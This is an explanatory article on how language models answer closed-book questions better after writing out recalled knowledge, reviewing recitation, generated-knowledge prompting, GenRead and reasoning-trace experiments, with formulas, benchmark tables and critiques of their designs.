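# Recitation and self-generated context: when a language model writes out recalled knowledge and then reads it

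## What happens when a language model writes out knowledge and then reads it?

A large language model that answers a factual question without looking anything up can answer at once, or it can first write down what it recalls about the subject from training and then read that text as it answers. The recalled text is called a recitation, whether or not it is true or repeats a source word for word. Researchers were prompting models for recitations by 2022. Reasoning models, which developers train to write out long working before they answer, now produce them without being asked. Reciting often raises accuracy, even though the model consults no outside source.

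### Weights and context

A language model produces text from its weights and its context. Its weights are numbers set during training. They hold what the model learned from its training text, and they do not change while it answers. Its context is all the text it conditions on to produce the next piece of output, including the instructions, the question, any supplied documents, and everything the model has written so far. Parametric knowledge is what a model can produce from its weights with no document supplied. A closed-book question tests this knowledge because the model must answer without documents or search.

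The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, either at random according to those probabilities (sampling) or by taking the most probable one (greedy decoding), adds it to the context and runs the model again. The model processes tokens it wrote earlier in the same way as tokens a user typed, apart from markers that show whose turn it is. Self-generated context is the part of the context that the model wrote before its answer.

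Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass the context through a stack of layers. The network keeps a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token and refines it from layer to layer. Attention moves information between tokens. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes how each attention head, a small component of a layer, reads the vectors at the current and earlier positions, weights them, and adds the result to the vector at the current position. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that each position has a key, which marks what kind of information is available there, and a value, which is the information itself. The better a key matches the information needed at the current position, the more of that value the head copies. The model can therefore use a name or number it wrote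 fifty tokens earlier when it writes the answer.

### The tenth decimal of pi

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recitation-Augmented Language Models*, explain the idea with a student who is asked for the tenth decimal of π in a closed-book exam. The student cannot answer directly, because hardly any textbook contains the sentence "the tenth decimal of π is 5". Textbooks do print the digits in order, though, so the student writes 3.14159 26535, counts to the tenth place after the point and reads off 5. This is an analogy, not an experiment, but each step carries over to a language model.

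A model that immediately answers a question about the tenth decimal of pi has to produce the right digit straight after the question, a continuation that appeared rarely or never in its training text. If it first writes out pi to ten decimals, each digit is easy to predict because it follows the earlier ones, as it does wherever the number is printed. The model then only has to pick out the tenth decimal from the digits in its context. This replaces one unfamiliar operation with two more familiar ones, although the model may still write a wrong digit or miscount.

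In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google model whose reasoning they could switch on or off, to name the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning off, it answered "Jitari Malla", which is wrong. With reasoning on, it listed the kings and gave the right name, Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The model's weights were the same both times. The researchers picked this case as an illustration, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

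### Two factors, one set of weights

The process has a compact formula, which Yu, Iter and colleagues (2022), in *Generate Rather Than Retrieve*, give in nearly the same notation. With q for the question, r for the recitation and a for the answer:

p(a | q) = Σ_r p(r | q) · p(a | q, r)

The first factor is the probability that the model writes the recitation r when given the question. The second is the probability that it answers a when both the question and r are in its context. The overall probability of answering a is the sum of the products of these two factors over all possible recitations. To use invented numbers for the pi example, suppose a model writes the digits correctly 90% of the time. It answers 5 in 95% of cases after a correct string and in 20% of cases after a faulty one. Its overall probability of answering 5 is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.875.

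Nobody computes the full sum, because there are far too many possible passages. In the training-free version of their method, Yu and colleagues use a single passage from greedy decoding instead. Sun and colleagues sample several recitations and choose the most common answer.

The writer is the model, or the stage, that produces the recitation, and the reader is the one that answers with the recitation in context. Usually they are the same model. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) shows this in its notation by using the same parameters, θ, to generate the reasoning and then the answer conditioned on it. Because the same weights determine both factors of the formula, an error that training left in them can enter twice, for example by putting a false date into the passage and then by making that date probable as an answer. The writer and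 reader can also be different models. Yu and colleagues passed some of their generated documents to a smaller reader that they had trained for the task.

The formula doesn't specify where r comes from, and in retrieval-augmented generation it comes from outside the language model. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) used the same sum, but each r was a passage from a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which they had cut into 21 million chunks of 100 words. A separate retriever with its own parameters scored the chunks against the question, and the sum ran over the few best matches. They called the generator's weights the parametric memory and the index of passages the non-parametric memory.

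This difference matters for provenance, the chain of sources behind an answer. A retrieved passage existed before anyone asked the question, so a sceptic can look it up. An operator can also replace the index with a newer one without changing the model, as Lewis and colleagues demonstrated. A recitation may not have existed anywhere until the model wrote it, so a reader may have no original passage to check, and an operator can't update outdated recitations by replacing an index.

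However, giving a model a document does not guarantee that its answer comes from that document. On the Natural Questions benchmark, a set of real search queries, the system of Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the right answer. It must have pieced those answers together from clues in the passages or taken them from its weights. A model can always draw on the knowledge in its weights when it reads a passage, whether the passage was retrieved or recited.

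### What passes from writing to reading

Each layer of the model computes a key and a value for every token of the recitation. The software stores these in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again at each step. The model uses this cache when it writes the answer, so one might suspect that the cache holds information that never appears in the transcript.

In a standard transformer, the tokens and the weights fully determine the key-value (KV) cache, which stores the keys and values computed at each position. Magarshak (2026), in *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries*, states this as the lemma KV_i = F(t_1, …, t_i), where KV_i stands for the keys and values at position i, t_1 to t_i are the tokens up to that point, and F is a function that the weights determine. The lemma holds because a forward pass, which is one run of the context through the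 layers, normally has no random element after training, so the same tokens in the same order always give the same keys and values. All the randomness comes from the choice of tokens. The paper is a single-author preprint about data compression, and some of its claims about compression are bold, but the lemma follows from the architecture and does not depend on them.

Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* by having six models generate 30 tokens with the cache, and then again without it, so that the software had to recompute every state. Under greedy decoding, the outputs matched token for token in all six. The models were small by current standards, from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. The researchers argue that size makes no difference because the property comes from the architecture. Their derivation supports this, provided that the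 hardware performs its arithmetic in the same order each time.

If a person pastes a recitation into the context after the same prompt, token for token, the model ends up in the same state as if it had written the passage itself. Under greedy decoding, the recitation adds no information in the strict sense, because the prompt and the weights already determine every token of it. Sampling adds only randomness, but that randomness can determine whether the passage is true and therefore what the model answers.

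When a language model reads what it has written, it can use stored vectors as well as the text itself. The vectors at the tenth digit of pi reflect the question and all the digits before it, and the same digit after another question would have different vectors. Because the model computed these vectors from the text, they save it some computation but give it no additional evidence.

Writing also changes how much computation can take place in sequence. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, point out that one forward pass through L layers lets information travel at most L steps. A longer prompt doesn't raise this limit. Only generating tokens and taking them back in as input does, so T written tokens give T passes in a row, linked by those tokens. An attention head in the third layer can read earlier positions only as they stood at that depth, so a result that emerges in the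 last layer can't reach the first layer of the next pass unless it has become a token. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) note in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that in a standard transformer, the written text is the only route by which information gets from later layers back to earlier ones. They also mention experimental architectures that reason in vectors instead of words, where the text is no longer a complete record of what one step passes to the next.

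### No new information, but better answers

Ma and Hewitt tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, on trivia questions from the TriviaQA benchmark, without documents or search. It scored 45.2% when they forced it to leave its reasoning empty and 60.1% when it could write first. That is a large improvement, given that the model could draw only on the question and its own weights for what it wrote. A much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved only from 11.8% to 12.7%.

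*Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) raises the same puzzle about reasoning in general, which improves our inferences even though it brings in no new data from the world. An ideal calculator of probabilities would gain nothing from writing things down, because its direct answer would already equal the sum over all recitations. But a language model's direct answer is a separate estimate, which can be worse than that sum.

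Prystawski and colleagues give the example of the question "What is the climate of France's capital?" Encyclopedia pages on France name Paris, and pages on Paris describe its climate, but few pages connect France directly with its capital's climate. A model that first writes that the capital is Paris can use two connections that were common in its training text, while a direct answer would need a rare one. Prystawski and colleagues proved a version of this for a simplified case in which variables form a chain and the training data contains only neighbouring pairs. For two variables that never appeared together, the idealised model's direct estimate is a uniform guess. The estimate that goes through the variables in between lies between that guess and the truth, so it is always closer to the truth, unless the uniform guess happens to be right. They then trained transformers on artificial data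 from networks of 100 variables, and intermediate steps helped only when the training samples had grouped closely related variables together.

This explains the climate of Paris well, and the tenth decimal of pi fairly well. It is a weaker explanation for questions such as the year a certain engineer entered a hall of fame, where no intermediate fact seems to be missing. Yet most of the questions on which Gekhman and colleagues found gains were of this simple kind. Part of the answer must be that a model can encode a fact in its weights and still fail to recall it when asked. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguish encoding from recall in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They count a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in a context like the one in which training presented it, and they test recall with questions that differ from that context. If many facts are encoded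 but hard to recall, writing something first could help the model recall them without adding any outside information.

### Three forms, and three loose words

This kind of self-generated context takes three main forms. The first is a separate recitation step, the method of Sun and colleagues, in which one prompt elicits a passage and another elicits the answer. The second is generated-knowledge prompting, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2022 for commonsense questions. A model writes relevant knowledge, and the answering model receives it as extra input. The third is a reasoning trace, the text that a reasoning model writes between the question and its final answer. It contains recalled facts alongside candidate answers and even plans for searches that the model cannot run.

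People call the resulting answers retrieved, memorised or inferred. Researchers use "retrieval" for quite different processes. Lewis and colleagues mean a search through an index of documents, whereas Sun and colleagues describe recitation as a kind of retrieval from the model's weights, and Gekhman and colleagues speak of "generative self-retrieval". Memorised and inferred answers are hard to tell apart in practice. Calderon and colleagues do not allow a model to reason while they test whether it has encoded a fact, because it could then infer the correct answer from a chain of other facts or make an educated guess.

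The student's answer about pi fits all three descriptions. The student had memorised the digits, fetched them from memory, and counted along the string to get the 5. Which description seems right depends on which step one has in mind, and none can be tested on a model until it is tied to something measurable.

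## How do recitation and generated-knowledge prompting work, and how much did they help?

Before reasoning models existed, a language model usually answered a factual question immediately. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers published several procedures for making it write out its knowledge first. All of them have a writing step and a reading step, but they differ in how many passages the first step produces and how the second turns these into one answer. In some, one model writes the passages and another reads them, which makes the results harder to interpret.

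### Self-talk

*Unsupervised Commonsense Question Answering with Self-Talk* (Shwartz, West and colleagues, 2020) presents an early procedure for answering multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. A person writes the openings of some questions, such as "What is the purpose of". The model completes each opening in five ways, then writes ten short answers, called clarifications, to every well-formed question. The procedure keeps the clarifications and discards the questions. The same model or another one then reads the problem with one clarification at a time and rates each answer option by how probable the combined text is. Each option keeps its best rating. For a puzzle about which of two graduates took longer to find a job, one clarification was "The purpose of the internship is to help people find jobs."

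With GPT-2 and other models of its generation, accuracy rose substantially on four of six benchmarks. On PIQA, which covers practical tasks such as sanitising a toothbrush, it rose from 63.4% to 69.5%, but on CommonsenseQA, a set of general questions about everyday concepts, it fell from 34.0% to 26.9%. Shwartz and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to judge clarifications that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and the workers considered only about 40% of them helpful. The researchers suggest that some of the others worked by adding words that happened to be associated with the right option. A gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model reading the text used the knowledge in it.

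### Generated knowledge prompting

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*, replaced the question openings with worked examples. Their prompt contains an instruction and five demonstrations, each pairing a question with a helpful statement written by a person. For "penguins have [blank] wings", the statement is "Birds have two wings. Penguin is a kind of bird." The researchers avoided statements that give the answer outright, such as "Penguins have two wings", because they wanted the writer to supply a premise from which the reader could infer it. The new question follows the demonstrations, and the writer samples 20 statements about it, each at most 64 tokens long.

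The reader then considers the question once on its own and once after each statement. With q for the question, k_m for statement number m, and k_0 for no statement at all, it chooses the answer

â = argmax_a max_m p(a | k_m, q)

The method scores each answer option by the highest probability the reader gives it with any single statement, then picks the option with the highest score. For example, when completing "clams have evolved to have [blank] shells", the reader gave "no" a probability of 0.37 and the correct "two" only 0.18. After the statement "Clams have a bivalve shell", the probability of "two" rose to 0.89.

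Under this rule, one statement decides the answer and the others have no influence, whereas the sum over all possible recitations counts every passage in proportion to its probability. The rule favours statements that make the reader confident, whether or not they are true. Liu and colleagues also tried adding up the probabilities over all the statements, which is closer to that sum. On QASC, a benchmark of school science questions, this gave 56.26%, compared with 58.32% for taking the maximum.

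The method set records on three benchmarks among systems that did not retrieve documents. On NumerSense, where a model fills in a missing number word, accuracy rose to 72.47% from a previous best of 66.18%. On QASC it rose from 76.74% to 80.33%. Readers with task-specific training generally gained less than readers without it. On CommonsenseQA, one with such training improved only from 85.18% to 85.34%.

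To test whether any extra text would have helped, Liu and colleagues gave the reader model other kinds of text from the same writer model. The table shows percent accuracy on development questions for T5, an 11-billion-parameter Google model, without task-specific training.

| Text before the question | NumerSense | QASC | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 48.16 | 39.89 |
| Random sentences | 68.5 | 49.35 | 21.79 |
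| Continuations of the question | 70.5 | 55.83 | 42.51 |
| Generated answers | 73.0 | 52.48 | 51.84 |
| Knowledge statements | 78.0 | 58.32 | 47.26 |

Random sentences added about one point on two benchmarks and hurt performance badly on CommonsenseQA, so the content of the text clearly matters. The other controls complicate the case for knowledge statements. On QASC, text that continued the question produced about three quarters of the gain that knowledge statements did. On CommonsenseQA, the reading model did better when given only the writing model's answers than when given its knowledge statements.

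### Two models, or one model reading itself

In these experiments, GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, wrote the statements, and T5 and models derived from it read them. A statement by GPT-3 can contain a fact that T5 could not produce under any prompt, so for T5 it works like a retrieved document.

On CommonsenseQA, T5 scored 39.89% alone and 47.26% with GPT-3's statements. GPT-3 scored 71.58% when it answered the questions itself after seeing a few examples, so using its own answers would have worked much better. On NumerSense, the two models together scored 78.0%, higher than T5 alone (67.5%) or GPT-3 alone (60.5%).

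A model that reads its own text cannot gain in this way, so any improvement has to come from better use of its weights or from something in the prompt. In one such test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-3 improved by 9.0% on NumerSense when it read its own statements. This is much better evidence for recitation than the records are. However, the prompt for writing the statements contained five demonstrations that people had designed for the benchmark, whereas GPT-3 had no examples when it answered without statements. Part of the gain may come from the demonstrations, which show the model what kind of fact is useful.

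*TSGP* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), by a different team from the one that introduced recitation, tested self-reading with GPT-2. The largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, wrote 20 statements for each question and kept the one most closely associated with the question by a statistical measure. This step alone raised its accuracy from 32.3% to 45.5% on CommonsenseQA and from 22.8% to 30.0% on OpenBookQA, another science benchmark. The team also reran self-talk with the same model, which scored 31.4% on CommonsenseQA, slightly below the baseline. The TSGP prompt also contained examples from the benchmark's training set that the baseline lacked, so the same reservation applies. Even so, one small model gained 13 points while both writing and reading the statements, so the benefit is unlikely to depend on a stronger writer.

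### Recite, answer and vote

Sun and colleagues, who introduced recitation, applied the idea to encyclopedic facts, with the same model as writer and reader. Their method, RECITE, has three steps:

1. The model sees a few questions, each with a passage that supports the answer, and then writes a passage for a new question.
2. The model reads this passage together with the question and answers by greedy decoding.
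3. The software repeats the process with 20 sampled passages and takes the most common answer.

The researchers repeat the recitation because a fact often appears in several places in the training text. Articles on London Bridge and on March 1973 may both mention that Queen Elizabeth II opened the bridge that month, so different recitations can lead to the same correct answer.

In tests by Sun and colleagues, reciting improved every model's score on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The score was exact match, the share of answers identical to a reference answer apart from details such as punctuation. With five examples in the prompt, Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters rose from 25.76% to 28.70%, and OPT, an open model with 30 billion, rose from 14.97% to 17.84%. On TriviaQA, OPT rose from 45.90% to 49.02%, and UL2, a Google model with 20 billion parameters, rose from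 48.73% to 53.42%. Smaller models gained more than larger ones on TriviaQA. Sun and colleagues suspect that trivia questions already contain so much context that strong models such as PaLM benefit less.

Some questions, such as which city houses the head office of the hotel company that the Oberoi family belongs to, need facts from two articles. The model then writes two passages in one go, so that it can recall the Oberoi Group in the first and the location of its head office in the second. On HotpotQA, a benchmark of such questions, PaLM scored 20.51% when answering directly and 26.46% with recitation. It scored 23.73% with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples show short reasoning steps instead of passages. Recitation and chain-of-thought prompting both used a vote over 20 attempts, so the comparison between them is fair.

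Sun and colleagues label the results for recitation and chain-of-thought prompting "20-path" but give the direct-answering results no such label, which suggests that the baseline had only one attempt per question. If it did, the published gains combine the effect of reciting with the effect of voting. Voting seems to have been essential for UL2 on TriviaQA, where a single sampled recitation led to a correct answer only 45.7% of the time, less often than direct answering did.

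Recitation may still have helped. A vote helps only when the attempts differ in useful ways, and 20 direct answers to the same prompt might keep repeating one mistake, whereas 20 recitations can approach a fact from different articles. The vote also roughly estimates the sum over all possible recitations. But the fair test would be a comparison with a vote over 20 direct answers, which Sun and colleagues don't report. Their figures measure the whole procedure, which takes many times the computation of a direct answer, and don't separate the effect of recitation from that of voting.

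### More varied passages

If the model samples cautiously, the 20 recitations tend to repeat each other, but if it samples more freely, it writes more false statements. Sun and colleagues therefore have the model sample passage hints. Each hint names a location in Wikipedia, such as the second paragraph of the section "Enforcement" in the article "Child support". The software removes duplicate hints, and the model writes a passage for each remaining hint by greedy decoding, so only the choice of hints is random. The model then reads all the passages together.

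With this variant, PaLM's score on Natural Questions rose further, from 28.70% to 32.20%. The variant needed extra training because PaLM's original training text usually left out section titles. The researchers had PaLM write questions about Wikipedia passages, then trained it for 10,000 steps to produce the right hint and passage for each question. The passages came from pages that Google's search engine had returned for users' queries, so the training exposed PaLM to relevant pages again. Some of the 3.5-point gain may come from that exposure rather than from the variety of the recitations.

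### Recited, retrieved and true passages

Sun and colleagues compared recitation with two ways of supplying real documents, using 1,024 questions from Natural Questions. One was to retrieve passages with BM25, a classic search method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question. The other was to supply the passage that human annotators had marked as containing the answer. The table gives exact match in percent.

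| Passage | UL2 | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.16 | 31.45 |
| Top result from BM25 | 16.31 | 33.20 |
| Recitation, with 20 attempts | 14.16 | 35.84 |
| True passage | 41.02 | 49.32 |

Codex, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 family, did better with its own recitations than with search, while UL2 did better with search. A stronger model may recite more accurately, which would explain the difference, but two models are too few to establish a pattern. The comparison also favours recitation, because the search method, BM25, supplied only one passage, compared with 20 recitations.

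The true passage helped far more than either alternative and quadrupled UL2's score. UL2 could therefore make good use of the right passage, but it rarely wrote that passage itself. Recitation gave UL2 about 13% of the improvement that the true passage did, and gave Codex about 25%.

An analysis of UL2's errors on TriviaQA also supports this. For 21.09% of the questions, the right answer appeared in none of the 20 recitations and none of the answers. For another 19.82%, at least one attempt gave the right answer but lost the vote. For only 5.66%, a recitation contained the right answer but the model never gave it. Better recitations or a better way of choosing among the attempts would therefore each have helped more than improving how the model used what it had recited.

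### Generate, then read

Yu and colleagues avoided the voting problem in the simplest version of their GenRead method. They asked InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, to "Generate a background document to answer the given question." The same model then read the document and answered the question. The prompt included no examples, and the model wrote only one document, using greedy decoding.

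Exact match on Natural Questions rose from 20.9% to 28.0%. On WebQuestions, another set of questions from search users, it rose from 18.6% to 24.6%, but on TriviaQA only from 57.5% to 59.0%. Yu and colleagues report an average gain of 6.9 points in their text, but the figures in their results table average 4.9. These results isolate the effect of a model reading its own text better than any others from the period, because the same model writes and reads the text, the prompt contains no examples, and there is no vote among several answers. The small gain on TriviaQA is also consistent with what Sun and colleagues suspected, that trivia questions leave less for a recitation to add.

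The generated document was often as useful as a retrieved one. InstructGPT scored 28.8% on Natural Questions with a document from Google search, slightly more than with one it generated itself. On WebQuestions, it scored 20.4% with a document from Google search, clearly less than with its own. With documents from BM25, it scored 19.7% on Natural Questions, worse than with no document.

Yu and colleagues suggest that generated documents are easier to read because the model writes them for the question. One of their example questions asks which city had Zeus as its patron god. A retrieved passage mentioned the sanctuary of Zeus at Olympia in a discussion of the ancient games, so a reader would have to infer the answer. One generated document consisted of the sentence "Zeus was the patron god of the city of Olympia." This states the answer instead of giving background, and the reader only has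 to copy one word. Liu and colleagues kept such sentences out of their demonstrations, but the GenRead prompt encourages them. When the model writes such a sentence, it is already answering the question, and the gain comes from letting it answer in a full sentence.

For a more elaborate version, Yu and colleagues wanted ten documents that covered different aspects of a question. Sampling ten times from one prompt gave a lot of repetition, so they varied the examples in the prompt:

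1. InstructGPT writes one document for each question in the training set.
2. GPT-3 converts every pair of question and document into a vector, and an algorithm sorts the vectors into ten clusters of similar pairs.
3. The software draws five pairs from each cluster and uses them as examples in a separate prompt, so that a new question receives ten documents from ten different prompts.

A separate reader with 3 billion parameters, trained for each benchmark, then read all ten documents. It scored 71.6% on TriviaQA with clustered prompts and 69.6% with plain sampling. Drawing the examples by cluster added only about one point over drawing them at random from the whole training set. The same reader scored 66.3% with ten Wikipedia passages from a trained retriever.

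On Natural Questions, however, Wikipedia did better than generated documents, at 50.1% to 45.6%. Yu and colleagues attribute this mainly to questions whose answers change over time. They also found that 29 of the 100 benchmark questions they examined had an ambiguous date or an incomplete list of accepted answers, so small score differences on it deserve little weight.

This version again uses two models, so the small reader could learn facts from InstructGPT that it didn't already have. Only the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, wrote documents that worked better than the retrieved ones. Combining generated and retrieved documents worked better than using either alone, which suggests that each supplied facts the other lacked.

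### Why a passage may be easier to write than an answer

Sun et al. and Yu et al. explain their results the same way. A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, where it learns to predict the next token in ordinary text. Writing a passage about a subject resembles this task more closely than giving a two-word answer straight after a question does, so a model may be unable to use some of its knowledge when it has to answer that way.

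The explanation is plausible, and the passage hints offer some support for it. PaLM could write the passages, but few-shot prompting was not enough to make it connect questions with section titles that had been missing from its training text. However, neither team varied how closely the written text resembled pretraining text while keeping its content and length the same, so their results would look much the same if the recalled facts helped for another reason, or if the model just benefited from the additional computation.

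### From prompts to reasoning traces

Reasoning models made many of these steps unnecessary. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), models released from late 2024 onward no longer need the prompt "think step by step". If a question calls for facts, the model can recite them in its reasoning trace, check them against each other, and try again, without a vote or a separate prompt to write them out.

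However, developers trained these traces mainly on tasks such as mathematics and programming, so the traces may not be ideal for recalling facts. Ma and Hewitt tested this by adding "think step-by-step" to the prompts of four reasoning models. The phrase raised accuracy on TriviaQA and Natural Questions by an average of 0.8 percentage points. GPT-5.2, the strongest of the four, improved from 90.8% to 91.5% on TriviaQA and from 57.0% to 58.1% on Natural Questions. On competition mathematics, the phrase slightly lowered the three smaller models' scores but raised GPT-5.2's. The effect is small, but it suggests that a model's default trace doesn't retrieve all the knowledge in its weights.

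Training made a larger difference. Ma and Hewitt rewarded GPT-OSS-20B for answering TriviaQA questions correctly, regardless of what it wrote in the trace. Its accuracy on new TriviaQA questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%, and on Natural Questions, which it had not trained on, from 30.7% to 34.9%. The average trace grew only from 94 to 107 tokens. In many cases where only the trained model was right, it had named the correct answer earlier in the trace rather than recited more background.

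Their experiment is the closest recent counterpart to the 2022 tests, but it doesn't repeat them, because its prompt told the model to "Think step-by-step" rather than to write a passage about the subject. A direct test would have a current reasoning model write a separate recitation before its usual trace, and compare this with a trace of the same length that starts from the question alone.

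## Which stored facts can a model use only after writing something first?

A benchmark marks an answer wrong whether the model never learned the fact or learned it but failed to produce it. Writing something first can help a model produce a fact it has learned, but it can help with an unlearned fact only if the model works out the answer from other facts. Researchers have tried to separate these cases by testing each fact in several ways in large models and by controlling what small models learn. In their results, writing matters most for obscure facts, for facts asked about in the reverse direction from the training text, and for facts that the model must compare, classify or combine before it can answer.

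### Encoded facts and known facts

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Each fact connects a subject, which comes first in the source text, with an object, which comes later. For example, one passage says that three former members of Friends Again formed the band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. A direct question names Love and Money and asks for the bassist, while a reverse question names Paterson and asks for the band.

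Two tasks test whether a model has encoded the fact. In one, the model sees the source text up to where the object would appear, usually about 100 words, and continues it. In the other, a question replaces the unfinished last sentence, because models trained for chat sometimes continue a text without giving the missing name. Four closed-book questions then test whether the model knows the fact. Two are direct and two are reverse, and each pair has one question worded like the source and one in everyday language.

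The models answered every item eight times, and Gemini-2.5-Pro graded the answers. The grade g(q) of an item q is the number of correct answers divided by the number of correct and incorrect ones, leaving out vague answers and refusals. With E_f for the two encoding tasks about a fact f and Q_f for the four questions, the definitions are:

f is encoded if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one q in E_f

f is known if g(q) > 0.5 for every q in Q_f

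Success on one encoding task is enough, but failure on one question means that the model does not know the fact. Calderon and colleagues chose this contrast because reproducing a fact once is evidence of storage, while knowledge should survive a change of wording or direction. The models do the encoding tasks without thinking, which here means writing a reasoning trace or, for models not trained to do so, following a chain-of-thought prompt. They answer the four questions both with and without it. This gives five profiles:

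- Encoding failure: the fact is neither encoded nor known.
- Recall failure: the fact is encoded but not known, even with thinking.
- Direct recall: the fact is encoded and known without thinking.
- Recall with thinking: the fact is encoded but known only with thinking.
- Inference without encoding: the fact is not encoded but is known with thinking.

The table shows the percentage of facts with each profile for four of the models. Gemma 3 is a family of open-weight Google models.

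| Profile | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3, 27B | Gemma 3, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Recall failure | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Direct recall | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Inference without encoding | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

By this test, Gemini-3-Pro encodes 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encodes 95%. Without thinking, however, Gemini-3-Pro fails to recall 26% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 fails to recall 34%. Making a model larger improves encoding more than recall. From the smallest Gemma model to the largest, encoding failures drop from 85% to 23%, while recall failures rise from 13% to 32%.

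In models trained to think, thinking recovers 40–65% of the facts that are encoded but not directly recalled. For facts that failed the encoding test, Calderon and colleagues give 5–15% in one place and 5–20% in another. The profile shares they report work out at about 4–19%, which fits the wider range better. Some of these rates are based on very few facts. For Gemini-3-Pro, only about 40 facts failed the encoding test, and thinking recovered about six of them. The comparison is firmer for GPT-5-mini, which failed to encode about 360 facts. Thinking recovered 19% of those and 52% of the facts the model had encoded but couldn't recall directly.

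Some facts that a model knows without thinking become unknown when it thinks, and these figures don't subtract those losses from the gains. With thinking, the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models gave the right answer more consistently across the eight attempts, so luck is not the main explanation for the gains. If thinking only made the answers more varied, a model would find the right answer more often but would rarely repeat it. With chain-of-thought prompting, the Gemma models did behave as if their answers had only become more varied, answering more questions correctly at least once but fewer reliably.

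### Facts from obscure pages

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least visited fifth. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. Most of the difference in this model therefore arises at recall, although researchers had often attributed errors on rare facts to a lack of storage.

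Thinking raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones. Direct recall was weaker for rare facts, and even with thinking, recall of them remained 12.5 points lower. Page views are only a rough measure of how often a fact appeared in the training text, and even obscure Wikipedia pages come from a source that developers tend to favour. Facts that appear only in a local newspaper, for example, may be missing from the weights, in which case recitation could not recover them.

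### Does completing a passage prove storage?

The encoding test gives the model about 100 words of context, from which it may be able to guess the next name. If so, the test overstates how much the model has stored, and some apparent recall failures involve facts it never learned.

The benchmark includes safeguards against this. Gemini-2.5-Pro chose the facts under instructions to reject any object that the preceding text gives away, such as "South Africa" after a statement that an airline is based in Johannesburg. Further checks then removed about two thirds of the candidates. But some of the recommended examples in the instructions are also easy to guess. One passage begins by giving "Fusarium wilt" as another name for Panama disease, and the name of the fungus, *Fusarium oxysporum* f. sp. *cubense*, is listed in the instructions as an excellent object to leave out. A model could get the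 first word from the passage and much of the rest from general knowledge of plant diseases.

The results suggest that clues in the passages can't explain most of the successes. The smallest Gemma model writes fluent English and was given the same passages, yet it encoded only 14% of the facts. The strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts when Calderon and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99, which rules out guesses that succeed only some of the time. However, a large model with wide background knowledge could still infer a fact confidently from the clues. A cleaner check would use passages about events after a model's training ended, because the model could complete those correctly only by guessing.

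The same doubt affects the recovery rates. Facts that a model can easily infer from a passage may also be easy to infer by thinking, which would make thinking look more effective on "encoded" facts even if nothing had been stored. Calderon and colleagues reply that their questions need no chain of reasoning, so recall is the simpler explanation. That is reasonable, but it relies on simplicity, and they accept that the rates alone can't rule out inference.

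The two definitions also make the gap between encoding and knowledge look larger, because a fact counts as encoded after one success in two tasks but as known only after four successes in four. GPT-5 directly recalled about 65% of its encoded facts by this standard, and 82.9% on the two direct questions alone. About half of its shortfall therefore comes from requiring it to answer in reverse, which the encoding tasks never test. GPT-5 still failed to recall about one encoded fact in six on the direct questions.

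### Answers a model can recognise but not produce

Another way to look for unused knowledge is to examine the vectors inside the network. A year before the experiment with the kings of Nepal, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, did this with three open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. If the reference answer was not among them, they added it. They then scored every answer and measured knowledge as

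K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

External scores used only the probabilities of the model's output, such as the probability of writing the answer, or of writing "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score came from a probe, a simple classifier that the researchers had trained on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal vectors. They define a model as having hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher K than every external score.

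For example, Volvo Buses makes the Volvo B58 bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and it never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gave eight pairs. The probability of writing each answer ranked the correct one higher in three pairs, the probability of "True" did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

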